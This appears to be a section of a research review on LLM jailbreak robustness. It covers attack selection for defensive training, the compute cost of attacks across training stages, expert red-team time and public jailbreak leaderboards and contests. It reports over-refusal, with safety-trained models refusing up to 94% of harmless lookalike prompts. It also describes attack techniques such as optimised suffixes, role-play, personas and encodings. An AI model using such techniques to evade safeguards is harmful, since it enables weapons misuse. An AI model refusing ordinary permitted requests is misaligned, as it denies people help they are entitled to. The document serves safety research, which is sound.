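Credits fairly measure each attack's contribution but can be misleading when choosing a set. Suppose a third attack adds 0.2 and doesn't overlap with the other two, so its credit is 0.2. A developer choosing two attacks by credit would pick the overlapping pair, worth 0.5, even though either of those attacks plus the third would be worth 0.6. In simulations with 20 attacks, choosing three to nine by their exact credits achieved 61% to 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Adding one attack at a time, always the one that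 helped most, achieved 83% to 85%.

Zhou and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with each type of attack and recorded how often it worked. They then put demonstrations based on that type into the model's prompt and measured how well the model resisted attacks. The rankings of attack types on these two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. These three types had the most notable results.

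| Type of attack | Success without a defence | Rank by success | Defensive value | Rank by value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised suffix (from an automatic search) | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play never broke this model, yet demonstrations of it were more useful than those of eight other attack types. The ranks exaggerate the differences in usefulness, since only 0.058 separates first place from seventh on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten types are also too few to measure a correlation precisely, so the true correlation could be absent or fairly strong.

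The demonstrations were in the prompt, so the experiment didn't change the model's weights, and fine-tuning might rank the attacks differently. Zhou and colleagues did fine-tune another model, Qwen2.5 7B, on many combinations of attacks, but to test whether they could predict the value of combinations they hadn't tried. Their predictions for 150 combinations, based on results from another 150, had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured values. This could save a developer a lot of testing, though even 150 fine-tuning runs would be expensive with a large model.

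A third experiment, again with demonstrations in the prompt, tested how well success rates work for choosing a set. The score gave 80% of the weight to resisting jailbreaks and 20% to answering XSTest's safe prompts. On Ministral 3 8B, the two most successful attacks scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.62 average of five random pairs and far below the best pair found, at 0.85. But the four most successful scored 0.86, compared with 0.53 for random sets and 0.94 for the best set found, with which they had three attacks in common. Success was therefore a poor guide for choosing two attacks and a fairly good one for choosing four. (The method that found the best sets chose them using the same score, which gave it an advantage.)

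### Training on the hardest prompts

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) changed the model's weights and ranked individual prompts instead of types of attack. They had Llama 3 8B answer 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times each, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

More than half the prompts never drew a harmful answer, and five always did. The remaining 2,388 drew one some of the time, so the model had something to learn from each of them and had also produced a safe answer it could imitate. The researchers sorted these prompts by how often they worked and fine-tuned the model on the harder half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. The harder half included prompts that worked only about 9% of the time.

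They repeated the process with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and also trained both models on a random half of the prompts. The "lookalikes" in the table are harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: lookalikes refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: lookalikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
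| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on attacks alone cut attack success to 1% to 3%, but the models then refused 74% to 94% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, across two test sets. They also refused 32% to 55% of plainly harmless prompts, up from about 5%. The same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary prompts had much less effect on refusals, so training on attacks clearly caused the increase.

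To reduce over-refusal, Gupta and colleagues alternated the attacks with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, each paired with a helpful answer. Refusals of lookalikes fell to between 30% and 72%, still well above the original models' rates, and attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Harmless examples had almost eliminated over-refusal in *WildTeaming at Scale*. That experiment also included many general examples, while Gupta and colleagues added none, which may explain the difference.

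The last two rows are the best available test of whether harder prompts make better fine-tuning data. On both models, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often after training on the hardest half of the prompts than after training on a random half. But the models trained on the hardest half also refused 14 to 19 points more of the lookalikes, so at least part of the gain may come from refusing more in general. Without lookalikes in the training data, the choice of prompts made little difference to attack success.

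### The cost of an attack at each stage of training

Success rates usually count every try as equal, but some attacks need far more computation than others. An automatic search may test 128 candidate strings at each step, while a role-play template needs no search at all. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore count the arithmetic operations that an attacker has to pay for. Running a model takes roughly this many:

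operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion operations. The researchers recorded how much computation an attacker had used per request, on average, by the time half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. Attackers had up to ten steps per request.

They tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after each stage of its training. The costs below are in trillions of operations.

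| Stage of training | Known jailbreak templates | PAIR | Automatic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | half never reached | half never reached |
| Training on preferences | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 26 | 72 | 504 |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that included WildJailbreak prompts. Each of the two later stages made it easier to break. With ten tries per request, known templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and 90% after the final stage. Lambert and colleagues had already reported that safety declined over these stages, but their figures greatly understate how much the decline helps an attacker who keeps trying.

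Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding only correct answers in the last stage may have weakened the model's refusals. Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed results too. They compared Qwen3 4B with a version given this training on attacks in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and that of known templates from 86% to 83%, but the automatic search's rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute the rise to the mismatch between the ordinary language of the training attacks and the odd strings the search produces.

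The safety-trained model's resistance also depended on the subject of the request. Breaking it with templates cost about five times as much for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. The researchers think uneven coverage in the safety data is a likely reason.

Increasing model size helped against only some attacks. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the resources needed for the automatic search rose twentyfold, while those needed for the templates rose less than threefold. All the models in this study were small, and none of the attacks was tailored to a particular defence.

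### Hours of expert work

Outsiders can't count operations in this way for commercial chatbots, but they can measure how long it takes them to break one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Xander Davies described how long a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took to break various models. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that keep producing accurate, harmful help over many exchanges.

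The team broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. This comparison covers only two models, and it may understate how much the safeguards improved, because the team was also getting better at attacking.

The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for biological misuse to about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training, and says greater general ability has helped only a little. In a red-teaming competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust.

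The team had still broken every model it had tested. Davies expected attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improved.

### Known attacks against the leading models

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard that compares companies' safeguards under the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities where people share jailbreaks. Twenty-three of the techniques, such as a technical manual with a gap for the model to fill, can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest modify an attack, for example by adding a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question.

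The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. The researchers adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tried an attack on all 72 requests in an area only if it had worked on at least half of a small sample and then at least half of a larger one. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

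| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The automatic judges missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers that human reviewers found, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

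When none of 1,000 random attacks turns out to be a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or hundreds of thousands of 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and these attacks tend to work better against the most robust systems.

AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, after the problem was addressed, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

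FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already have defences against each class in their products. The results support this, since two companies' models withstood all 1,500 attacks. But FAR.AI sent its prompts through each company's public interface, where filters and safety training work together, so the results don't show whether the defences are in the models' weights.

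Three of FAR.AI's five recommendations are for system-level safeguards, which would monitor a model's reasoning, monitor its activations, and filter its inputs and outputs. Only one is mainly about training, for which FAR.AI recommends the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers.

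It is also unclear what changed between versions of Grok. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

A known attack doesn't always lead to an effective repair. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. DeepSeek may never have trained against that jailbreak, or it may have tried and failed.

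### The latest results

Some jailbreak attempts still work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rates are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they are 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

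Rates this low still add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 50 times to get help with chemical weapons would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once on Astra and about a 95% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and occasional successes don't amount to a universal jailbreak.

In Gray Swan's public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break various models, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. Most people who attack a current chatbot may therefore fail, and a minority of skilled or persistent attackers may supply nearly all the successful attacks that a developer could learn from.

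These success rates don't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. The index includes a test of common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without filters, so only the proprietary models can benefit from system-level safeguards.

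Over-refusal can also change after a model is deployed. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same biology questions over time. Most models' results were stable between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.
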